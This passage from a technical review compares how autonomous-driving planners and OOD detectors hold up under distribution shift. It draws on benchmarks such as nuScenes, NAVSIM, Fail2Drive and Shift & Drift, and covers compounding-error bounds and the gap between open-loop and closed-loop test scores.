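The methods above mostly estimate performance over a whole dataset, but a car also has to decide from moment to moment whether to rely on its model. *OOD detection* flags single inputs that differ from the training data, but the model may still handle those inputs correctly. The Caltech photographs, for example, were far from the training data but easy to classify. OOD detection can also miss errors on familiar inputs, such as when a planner trained in Los Angeles turns illegally at a New York red light that resembles those in its training data.

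In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how closely the two properties are related. They applied 21 OOD detectors to 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows how often three of the detectors rank a pair of images correctly, where 50% is chance.

| Detector | Unfamiliar vs correctly classified | Unfamiliar vs misclassified | Misclassified vs correctly classified |
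|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM (feature correlations) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The network's confidence often fails to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones it misclassifies. GRAM recognizes unfamiliar images equally well whether the network classifies the familiar ones correctly or not. But it doesn't indicate which familiar images the network misclassifies, so a car that relied on GRAM alone would get no warning of those mistakes.

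Held-out accuracy does not reliably predict how well OOD detection will work either. Among networks up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (correlation 0.38), but among more accurate networks the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Many of the weaker networks had been through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of images, raise accuracy but narrow the range of the network's scores, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The best detector also depended on how the network was trained. All the main results come from one convolutional architecture, and the unfamiliar images mostly show new kinds of object, not familiar objects in new conditions.

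Detectors that measure an image's distance from the training data have given the most consistent results on driving images with artificial weather or adversarial changes, while detectors that reconstruct the image have been less reliable. These tests count it as a success when a detector flags a changed image, even if the change would not make the car drive badly.

### Robust imitative planning

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to link unfamiliarity to driving decisions. Its method, robust imitative planning, trains several models on the same expert driving. Each model scores a proposed path by the log probability that an expert would take it. The method uses the variance of these scores to measure unfamiliarity.

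Suppose three models score path A at −1, −1 and −12, and path B at −3, −3 and −4. A planner that used only the first model would choose A. The models disagree much more about A (variance 26.9) than about B (variance 0.2). The method's cautious version judges each path by its worst score and chooses B. Another version uses the average score and also chooses B.

Filos and colleagues trained planners in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on roads unlike any in that town. Two earlier planners had succeeded on almost 100% of standard test drives in a second town, but they succeeded on only 8% and 20% of drives at roundabouts. A more cautious planner succeeded on 42%. It also did better than the stronger of the two earlier planners on hills (88% versus 70%) and at unusual turns (87% versus 74%).

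To test whether the variance could warn of a crash, the researchers collected 50 scenes per method that ended in one and looked at the scores four seconds before it. The variance was a useful warning sign, but a single model's score was not. This test is closer to what a car needs than one on altered images, because the outcome is a crash. However, a planner that still fails at more than half of roundabouts needs some other response to a warning.

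Another version of the planner requests a path from an expert whenever the variance exceeds a threshold, and learns from that path. Success improved with the number of expert demonstrations, although Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method learns inefficiently and can forget earlier skills. The planner also requests help only when its models disagree, and models trained on the same recordings can agree on the wrong path.

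## Tests on recorded driving data

Recordings of human driving, or *logs*, are the cheapest way to test a planner in a new city. The planner receives the recorded camera images and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Researchers then calculate two numbers. The *displacement error* is the average distance between the planned positions and the positions the human driver reached. The *collision rate* is the share of plans that would have hit another road user if everyone else had moved as they did in the recording.

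### Planners in new cities

Early work on transfer between countries dealt with perception. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, found that systems for locating cars in three dimensions did much worse abroad, largely because American cars are bigger than German ones. Adjusting for the average size of local cars recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Planners also have to cope with different roads and rules. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained the end-to-end planner SparseDrive on only the Boston part of nuScenes. They then tested it in Boston and in three districts of Singapore:

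| Test location | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The planner did worse in every Singapore district than in Boston. Part of the difference may come from an inflated Boston score, since the usual nuScenes test set includes streets that also appear in the training data. The change of city also involves a concept shift, because people in Singapore drive on the left.

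One-North and Queenstown have almost the same displacement error, but the collision rate is 4.5 times higher in One-North. Displacement error doesn't depend on the direction of the error or on what is nearby. Stopping a metre short of the human driver's position is usually harmless, but ending up a metre to the side may put the car in the path of a bus. In a small set of Singapore scenes where road users interact closely, the displacement error was only 0.84 m, lower than in any of the three districts, but the collision rate was 1.15%.

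Displacement error and collision rate can also rank planners differently. When Fang and colleagues added artificial snow to nuScenes images, CoIRL-AD had the lowest displacement error of the six planners, at 0.64 m. But its collision rate was 0.53%, higher than the 0.40% of DiffusionDrive, which had a displacement error of 1.03 m.

Collision rates this low depend on very few events. They are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds, so a single collision among 3,000 plans, at three seconds only, gives a rate of 0.01%. In the scenes with close interaction, the collision rate fell from 1.15% to 0.19% after an artificial change to the brightness of the images, more likely by chance than because bad lighting helps. The ratio between One-North and Queenstown is therefore uncertain too.

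Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, tested transfer in the other direction. Their benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, trains models on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tests them in Boston. The table compares these models with models trained on both cities:

| Task and measure | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, mean average precision | 16.5 | 10.2 |
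| Mapping the surroundings, overlap with the true map | 76.0% | 43.5% |
| Planning, displacement error | 0.87 m | 1.05 m |
| Planning, collision rate | 0.37% | 0.44% |

Some of these differences come from the amount of training data, because the Singapore part contains only 44% of the training samples. Even so, the tasks differed greatly. Detection and mapping scores fell by about 40%, while displacement error rose by 20% and the collision rate by 18%. Each task used a different model, so the results do not prove that the planner would work well without accurate perception.

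The planning measures used in these tests appear to be insensitive to perception. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a driving benchmark of the same name, reports that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios involve driving straight ahead. A "blind" planner that received only the car's own motion achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes. Such a planner could move to a new city with hardly any increase in displacement error, even though it would be extremely dangerous in both cities.

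Qian and colleagues also tried to improve transfer by pretraining on synthetic images. They compared their own method, CityGen, with an older one called Panacea. Both gave a displacement error of 0.98 m in Boston, but the collision rate was 0.35% with CityGen and 0.56% with Panacea.

### Adapting without local demonstrations

Logs can also supply starting positions for a closed-loop test. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, using nuPlan, a large driving dataset from the United States and Singapore. The policy under test controlled all moving vehicles for nine seconds, and a vehicle succeeded if it reached its goal in that time.

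A policy trained by imitation in Boston succeeded in 42% of Singapore scenarios. It left the road in 36.0% and collided in 3.9%, with some overlap, and ran out of time in another 20.5%. A policy trained in Singapore did no better in Boston. In one Boston scene, its vehicle kept to the left, as in Singapore, and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on after 3.6 seconds.

The researchers' method, NOMAD, adapts the policy without recordings of people driving in the target city. It builds a simulator from the city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and copies of the policy drive all the vehicles. Each copy receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty for departing from the original policy keeps the driving humanlike. After this training, the failure rate in Singapore fell from 57.7% to 7.7%, and the share of scenarios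 in which the vehicle left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. The same training on Boston roads helped much less, so the local map was important. The simulator gives the policy positions and road geometry directly, so the test does not measure errors in perception.

A comparison policy trained by imitation on 3,200 Singapore scenarios succeeded in only 55% of Singapore tests, which Wang, Rahmani and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data and to compounding errors. Changing cities therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the Boston policy's failure rate, and most of the remaining failures occur even without a change of city.

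### Compounding errors

An imitation policy causes its own covariate shift when it drifts away from the states the expert reached, as described in the first section. Open-loop tests cannot detect this shift.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a worst-case bound on the damage. Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the expert's states, that the policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, then

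$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The policy stays on the expert's path until its first mistake, and the probability that it makes a mistake during the drive is at most $T\varepsilon$. After the mistake, it may do everything wrong for the rest of the drive, which adds a cost of at most $T$. The expected added cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \cdot T = T^2\varepsilon$.

A planner that makes ten decisions per second and errs on one in 10,000 is 99.99% accurate in an open-loop test. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions, so the bound is $600^2\times0.0001=36$ bad steps, or 3.6 seconds. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected number would be 0.06. For a ten-minute drive, the bound is 3,600 bad steps out of 6,000, compared with 0.6 for isolated mistakes. These are upper limits rather than forecasts because real cars can often recover, but the open-loop score is the same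 whether or not they do.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects training data from the states that the policy itself reaches. The policy drives, and an expert labels each state with the action they would take. Developers add these examples to the training set, retrain the policy and repeat. After enough rounds, the extra penalty is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states from these drives, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the penalty if the expert then takes over.

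If the expert needs at most two seconds to recover, $u$ is 20. With the same error rate as before, the bound is $20\times600\times0.0001=1.2$ bad steps in a one-minute drive, down from 36, and it grows in proportion to the length of the drive. The error rate may be higher than in the open-loop test, because the states the policy reaches can be harder than those the expert reaches. Collecting the labels is also difficult, because someone has to let an imperfect policy drive and judge the correct steering without feeling the car respond. An easier way to reveal poor recovery is to push the policy off course on purpose, as the noise-injection track of the simulator benchmark Shift & Drift does.

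*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that longer drives need not make imitation harder. Suppose the expert follows one of a million candidate rules and applies the same rule at every step. A rule that departs from the expert's on a share $p$ of drives matches all $n$ recorded drives with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, any rule that matches every recording departs from the expert's on at most 0.17% of new drives, at 95% confidence, whether a drive lasts a minute or an hour. If the penalty for a drive is at most 1, regardless of its length, the expected extra penalty is at most 0.0017. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because longer recordings contain more decisions and so allow a lower error rate per decision.

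The argument relies on matching the expert's actions exactly, which is impossible for continuous quantities such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even if the expert acts smoothly and the physical system tends to correct disturbances by itself. For example, if an error of 1 cm grows by 10% at each step, it reaches 1.2 m after 50 steps, or five seconds. The result applies to policies that choose a single action as a smooth function of the current state. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at once, can avoid exponential growth.

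### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found in a simulator that two driving models with the same prediction error could differ greatly in how well they drove. Dauner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about planners in 2023. In that year's nuPlan competition, the method with the best open-loop score did poorly in closed-loop tests.

Compounding errors are one reason for the disagreement. Another, which Guan and colleagues point out, is that open-loop scores often penalize valid alternatives to what the human driver did. If the driver passed a parked van slowly, a planner that passes it safely at normal speed gets a large displacement error.

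The NAVSIM benchmark replaces displacement error with a short simulation. The planner sees a real recorded scene and commits to a path for four seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where NC is 0 after most collisions for which the car is at fault, DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, TTC is time to collision, EP is progress along the route and C is comfort. All five run from 0 to 1. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores $(5+3+2)/12=0.83$, however far it is from the human's path, while a plan that hits a pedestrian scores zero.

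A planner's score depends on the choice of scenes as well as the scoring formula. On unselected recordings, a planner that keeps its speed and direction scores 79%, not far below the 91% that human drivers score. *NAVSIM* removes scenes that this simple planner handles well and scenes in which the human driver's path scores badly. On the remaining scenes, the simple planner scores 22% and human drivers score 95%.

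*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still classes the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test because the planner acts only once. The second version also partly tests recovery. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstruct each scene in 3D and render views from positions up to 2 m to either side of the human's path. The planner must plan again from each position. Positions closest to the end of its first plan count most towards the final score, so the test concentrates on situations the planner would probably have reached.

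To test whether the new score predicts closed-loop driving, 83 planners were run in the nuPlan simulator. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. A one-stage test, similar to the first version of NAVSIM, had an $R^2$ of 0.7, and the new two-stage test had an $R^2$ of 0.8. These planners received exact positions and maps instead of camera images. Their quality also varied widely, from simple rules such as keeping a constant speed to strong planners, which makes a high $R^2$ easier to achieve.

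Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results for camera-based planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. For eight planners, the Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For displacement error, they report a correlation of −0.36 over seven planners, although the scores they list give −0.14. Lower error is better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. These correlations are imprecise because there are so few planners, and a single planner's closed-loop score varies by about 5 points between runs.

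A good predictor of the closed-loop score is not necessarily a good predictor of safety. The planner SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It ranked third of the eight planners overall in NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score in NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and run out of time. Across the eight planners, progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, while avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45.

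A planner's NAVSIM score on clean images may also be a poor guide to its score on degraded ones. Fang and colleagues tested seven planners on clean images and on the same images with strong random noise:

| Planner | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GoalFlow | 91.4 | 88.1 |
| WoTE | 89.9 | 79.7 |
| MeanFuser | 89.0 | 75.5 |
| DriveLaW | 89.0 | 79.1 |
| LTF | 88.8 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.0 | 78.1 |
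| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.1 | 86.1 |

The planner with the lowest clean score came second on noisy images. The Kendall rank correlation between the two columns is 0.29, counting MeanFuser and DriveLaW as tied on clean images. Here too, models with similar in-distribution scores, all within 4.3 points of each other on clean images, differ widely after a shift.

### More data and larger models

Open-loop and closed-loop results can improve together when developers scale up a single design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of transformers trained at the robotaxi company Waymo on about 500,000 hours of human driving. The models predict the movements of Waymo's car and other road users from their past positions, the road layout and traffic lights. As training compute increased, open-loop loss fell as a power law and closed-loop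 results in a simulator improved. Wang, Jiang and colleagues give the closed-loop failure rate as $aC^b+K$, where $C$ is compute, $b$ is negative and $K$ is the failure rate that remains however large $C$ becomes.

The models choose from a fixed list of small movements instead of predicting exact coordinates. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this reduces compounding errors, which might help explain why the two kinds of result agree. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports that results on both kinds of test follow power laws as the amount of training data grows.

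*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, found a power law only in open-loop tests. The researchers trained a planner on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations. In open-loop tests, displacement error was proportional to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188, so ten times as much data reduced it by 35%. In closed-loop tests, safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, while compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly.

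This result conflicts less with Waymo's than it seems. The closed-loop scores have a maximum, so they must level off even if the number of failures keeps falling by a constant factor. Zheng and colleagues also used only 100 closed-loop scenarios, compared with 1,300 open-loop ones, and acknowledge that the two test settings were not fully aligned.

The mix of training data mattered as well as the amount. Quadrupling the number of examples of two rare manoeuvres, with the total amount of training data held constant, reduced displacement error on those manoeuvres by 23% to 33%. A planner's average error can therefore stay about the same while its performance in a particular situation changes a lot.

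Even where open-loop and closed-loop results both follow a power law, open-loop loss may not show which of two trained planners is better. Planners of similar size but different design may have the same loss and still differ in how they recover from mistakes.

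## Tests in driving simulators

In simulators, researchers can run closed-loop tests under conditions that would be dangerous or impossible to arrange on a road, and can change one condition while holding others fixed. Three studies from 2026 compare how planners drive before and after a distribution shift. In all three, some planners perform almost identically on the in-distribution test but very differently after the shift.

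### Changing one factor at a time

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe a driving environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the car meets other cars or animals. They trained policies to steer from camera images, using 14 drives recorded on rural roads on dry summer days, with other cars on the road. They then tested the policies with one, two or three factors changed.

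The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes in which the car can leave the recorded path. A run succeeds if it lasts the full 200 steps, which take just under seven seconds at 30 frames per second. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | No change | One factor | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
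| Vision transformer | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Convolutional network, last 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| Vision transformer, last 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |

The first three policies all have perfect in-distribution scores, so the in-distribution test cannot rank them. After one change, their success rates range from 41% to 89%. Some in-distribution rankings also reverse. The two policies that see the last 16 frames fail about 40% of the time in familiar conditions, but after one change both do better than the convolutional network, which had a perfect in-distribution score.

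BLIP-2 is a large model pretrained on images and text. Mallak and Maalouf kept its weights fixed and trained only a small transformer on its output. The resulting policy takes about 2.4 seconds to process an image, which is far too slow for driving, compared with 17 milliseconds for the plain vision transformer. A policy using features from CLIP, which is much faster, had a success rate of 86.9% after one change, so most of the benefit does not require BLIP-2.

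Some changes reduced success much more than others. Averaged over the policies, moving from rural to urban roads reduced success by 31%, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. The effects of combined changes were not additive. An urban scene at night reduced success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, but moving from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%.

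Success rates also vary widely among environments with the same number of changes. The BLIP-2 policy's 89% success rate after one change is an average over five environments. The policy succeeded in 92% to 98% of runs in four of them, but in only 60.6% on urban roads on a dry summer day. It did better on urban roads at night (84.8%) and in the rain (80.7%), although those environments differ from the training data in two ways. The average for three changes covers only three environments. One of them is a snowy rural road with animals, where the policy succeeded in 98.7% of runs, which helps explain why the average is higher for three changes than for two.

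Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights at night may restore some useful visual detail. Another possible reason is that the environments show different streets, since VISTA relies on recorded drives. If the dry urban recording has sharper bends than the rainy one, the bends as well as the weather affect the comparison.

Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 policy's training data improved the weakest result, raising the success rate on dry urban roads in daytime from 60.6% to 70.1%. Success in the original conditions fell from 100% to 98.3%, so a developer choosing by the original test would have kept the policy that did worse on the urban roads.

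### Paired routes

In VISTA, a change of environment can bring other changes with it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) controls for this by testing planners in the CARLA simulator on pairs of routes with the same location, road layout and traffic. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation that the planners were trained on, and the other contains a modified version. The 100 pairs have an average route length of 219 metres and cover 17 kinds of modification. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car stands at an unusual angle. Developers are not allowed to train on the modified situations.

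The benchmark reports two numbers for each planner. The success rate (SR) is the share of routes completed successfully. The driving score (DS) is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that gets smaller with each infraction. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\cdot\text{DS}\cdot\text{SR}}{\text{DS}+\text{SR}},$$

which is closer to the lower of the two. A planner with a driving score of 90 and a success rate of 30% gets 45, while the ordinary average would be 60.

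| Planner | Familiar routes (HM) | Shifted routes (HM) | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | 11.5% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | 24.0% |
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | 19.7% |

The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, dropped from first place to second. TransFuser++, which detects objects with a camera and a laser scanner, rose from third to first.

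Scores fell most in situations that require unfamiliar behaviour. For the four strongest planners, the combined score fell by 53.6% on average in this category. In one test, trucks or hay bales block the whole road, and the car must wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score here, although it received the obstacles' exact positions as input. In another test, a wall stands across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. All four planners' scores fell from around 100 to zero. TransFuser++ failed even though its laser scanner measures distance, which a printed picture does not change.

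SimLingo, which uses a language model, did especially badly when pedestrians were walking along its lane. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of the runs. The text it generated often described a car or cyclist that did not exist.

These drops reflect harder tasks as well as unfamiliar conditions. In the tests with a blocked road, a wall or walking pedestrians, the familiar route has no hazard. Even a hazard that the planners knew from training would probably have lowered their scores, so some of the 53.6% drop is due to the harder task.

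The pairs that swap one obstacle for another better isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. The four planners lost 33.6% on average when the car had to steer around an object with an unfamiliar appearance or layout, but 7.2% when it only had to brake for something unfamiliar. The planners therefore seem to generalize much better when slowing down for an unknown object than when driving around one.

Tests with modified construction sites reveal some of the shortcuts behind these failures. TransFuser++ scored 33.2 at standard sites and zero when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT 2.0 went from 100 to zero when the traffic cones were removed but the sign remained. It also swerved unnecessarily for a mailbox on the centre line, about where CARLA usually puts a cone. On standard routes, cones and signs always accompany the obstacle, so those routes can't distinguish a planner that reacts to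 these cues from one that recognizes a blocked lane.

A rule-based planner with full access to the simulator's data scored 96.3 on the familiar routes and 94.6 on the shifted ones. The second score confirms that the shifted routes are drivable, but it is not evidence of generalization, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the planner's rules to cover the new situations.

### New cities

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners on real traffic from cities that were not in the planners' training data. They converted drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios for the nuPlan simulator. The recordings contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's usual data. They also include road users that other vehicles would hide from a car's sensors, so the simulated scene stays complete when a planner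 leaves the recorded path. The planners receive object positions and maps, so these tests do not cover perception.

The table compares scores on Val14, the standard nuPlan test, with scores in the new cities, both out of 100. The last column gives Val14 scores when the simulator adds strong, slowly varying errors to the controls.

| Planner | Method | Val14 | New cities | Val14 with control errors |
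|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 87.08 |
| PLUTO | imitation with added rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 63.39 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 70.45 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 42.69 |

Four of the planners score within 4 points of each other on Val14, but their scores in the new cities span almost 36 points.

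Cars often scored low because they stopped making progress, not because they crashed. CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided at-fault collisions in 89.25% of the new scenarios, but CaRL covered 83% of the human driver's distance and PDM-Closed only 50%. Both planners' collision rates were still roughly four to six times those that *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports for the familiar roads of Val14.

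The results also depend on the mix of cities. In Sindelfingen, Diffusion Planner scored 49.2 and PLUTO 11.9, but in Munich Diffusion Planner scored 21.5 and PLUTO 45.6. Diffusion Planner is slightly ahead overall because 490 of the 1,182 scenarios are from Sindelfingen. If every city counted equally, PLUTO would lead 46.9 to 33.1.

Scores also depend on how the simulator moves the other vehicles. The scores above come from the non-reactive mode, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive mode, simple rules control the other vehicles, so they can brake for the planner's car. Neither mode reproduces how real drivers would respond. In the new cities, PLUTO's score rose from 36.74 in the non-reactive mode to 63.03 in the reactive mode, and it moved up to second place. This 26-point difference is larger than most of the differences between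 planners.

### Looser scoring thresholds

Canevaro and colleagues also changed the scoring for the new cities. Under nuPlan's default rules, the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 there, mainly because the rules counted safe manoeuvres in narrow, crowded streets as violations. Looser thresholds brought the human score back to about 90. For example, a car could leave the drivable area by up to 3 metres instead of 0.3, and the required time to collision fell from 1 second to 0.5.

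A looser threshold cannot lower a score, so the planners' losses would have been at least as large under the default rules. The ranking might also have been different. CaRL sometimes enters the opposite lane to get around a pedestrian or a parked vehicle, so it may benefit more from the looser threshold than a planner that stops and waits.

### Errors in the controls

The other part of *Shift & Drift* tests whether planners can recover when the car does not do exactly what they tell it to. This addresses the compounding errors discussed in the previous section, because the disturbance pushes the car away from the states that an expert would reach. The simulator adds errors to the planner's commands for acceleration and steering rate. In one version, the errors at each time step are independent. In the other, each error $x_k$ depends on the one before:

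$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\theta x_k\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, $\sigma$ sets the strength, and $\theta=2$ per second pulls the error back towards zero. An error therefore fades over about half a second, like a brief gust of wind.

At the same $\sigma$, these drifting errors are typically about half as large as the independent ones, but they did more damage. Diffusion Planner's Val14 score fell from 89.87 to 63.40 with strong independent errors and to 52.90 with strong drifting ones. Independent errors partly cancel out, while drifting errors keep pushing the car the same way. In one example, Diffusion Planner gradually left the centre of its lane and crossed into oncoming traffic.

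PLUTO and PDM-Closed differed by 0.04 points on the undisturbed test but by 7 points with strong drifting errors. CaRL lost less than 7 points, while the three planners trained by imitation lost between 29 and 42.

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that control errors compound the difficulty of a new city. Their figures do not support this very well, because the same drifting errors lowered every planner's score by less in the new cities than on Val14, both in points and as a share of its score. PLUTO lost 7 points in the new cities and 29 on Val14. One probable reason is that a planner that already scores zero in many scenarios cannot score lower in them. The looser thresholds may also leave some of the worse driving unpenalized.

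### CaRL's reward and the test score

CaRL had the highest score in every one of these comparisons, but its training goal closely resembles the test score. Jaeger and colleagues trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy drives in a simulator and learns from a numerical reward. At each step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=\text{RC}_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T,$$

where $\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 normally and lower during a minor violation such as speeding. A collision ends the run and gives a penalty of $T=1$. If the car completes 0.4% of the route in a step while a penalty factor of 0.5 applies, it earns 0.2.

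The reward is designed so that the policy that earns the most reward also gets the best test score. This was not always true of earlier rewards. One popular reward favoured standing still at a red light, so some policies learned to wait through green lights until the next red.

Like CaRL's training reward, the nuPlan score rewards progress and penalizes collisions, so CaRL is still tested on the goal it trained for when it drives on a new city's roads. Planners trained by imitation learned to copy human drivers, which the score does not directly reward. CaRL's lead may therefore come partly from how the test is scored.

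Matching the score cannot be the only explanation, because PDM-Closed is also designed to make safe progress and still lost 45 points. Canevaro and colleagues suggest two further reasons: CaRL learned to recover from the many mistakes it made during training, and it trained with both reactive and non-reactive traffic. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes.

A planner can score higher than another and still cause more collisions. In reactive traffic in the new cities, CaRL scored 70.27 and PDM-Closed 49.95, but CaRL caused a collision in 15.6% of scenarios and PDM-Closed in 9.9%. CaRL scored higher because it made far more progress. A developer mainly concerned with avoiding collisions might reasonably prefer PDM-Closed.

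### Whether the ranking survives

Neither *Fail2Drive* nor *Shift & Drift* reports how well the in-distribution ranking predicts the ranking under distribution shift, so the Kendall rank correlations below were calculated from their published tables. Two rows use scores from *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which added five planners to the Fail2Drive comparison.

| Comparison | Planners | Kendall correlation |
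|---|---|---|
| *Shift & Drift*, non-reactive traffic | 5 | 0.60 |
| *Shift & Drift*, reactive traffic | 5 | 0.60 |
| *Fail2Drive*, all learned planners | 7 | 0.81 |
| *Fail2Drive*, top four | 4 | 0.33 |
| Extended comparison, all learned planners | 12 | 0.76 |
| Extended comparison, familiar-route score above 70 | 9 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.6 among five planners means that eight of the ten pairs kept their order. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random ordering would do at least as well about 12% of the time. For the top four planners in *Fail2Drive*, the figure is 37.5%. The results for seven and twelve planners are much less likely to have arisen by chance.

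The in-distribution score best predicts how planners rank on the shifted routes when the comparison includes weak planners. TCP and UniAD are far behind the others on both the familiar and the shifted routes. The correlation is lower among the strong planners, which are the only ones a developer would consider. It was also lower among image classifiers of similar accuracy.

The correlation also varies by city. In non-reactive traffic, the Val14 ranking correlates at 0.8 with the ranking in Berlin and at zero with that in Sindelfingen. Some of this variation is probably chance, because there are only five planners, but a developer who relied on the average of 0.6 could easily misjudge how the planners rank in a particular city.

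A planner's in-distribution score is a poor predictor of how many points it will lose under distribution shift. In the extended *Fail2Drive* comparison, the planner BevAD fell 10 points, from 85.3 to 74.9, while BLUE fell 19, from 84.8 to 65.6. In *Shift & Drift*, CaRL and PLUTO were one point apart on Val14 but lost 21 and 56 points in the new cities. The planners partly kept their ranking under these shifts.

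Improvements to a single planner may carry over to shifted routes more reliably. BLUE adds a small network to SimLingo that decides when the planner should generate text before acting. This raised the score by 3.9 points on the familiar routes and 3.4 points on the shifted ones. However, BLUE still lost 22.7% of its score under the shift, almost as much as the 23.1% SimLingo lost.

Planners can rank differently on short and long routes. On the short routes of Bench2Drive, HiP-AD has a driving score of 86.8, slightly ahead of SimLingo (85.1) and TransFuser++ (84.2). On Longest6 v2, another CARLA benchmark, with routes of 1 to 2 kilometres and up to 21 hazards each, Ling and colleagues report scores of 23 for TransFuser++, 22 for SimLingo and only 7 for HiP-AD. Route length may not fully explain the reversal, because the two benchmarks also use different towns and HiP-AD learned from a different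 expert. Still, the reversal suggests that short tests are a poor basis for choosing a planner.

### Training seeds and new towns

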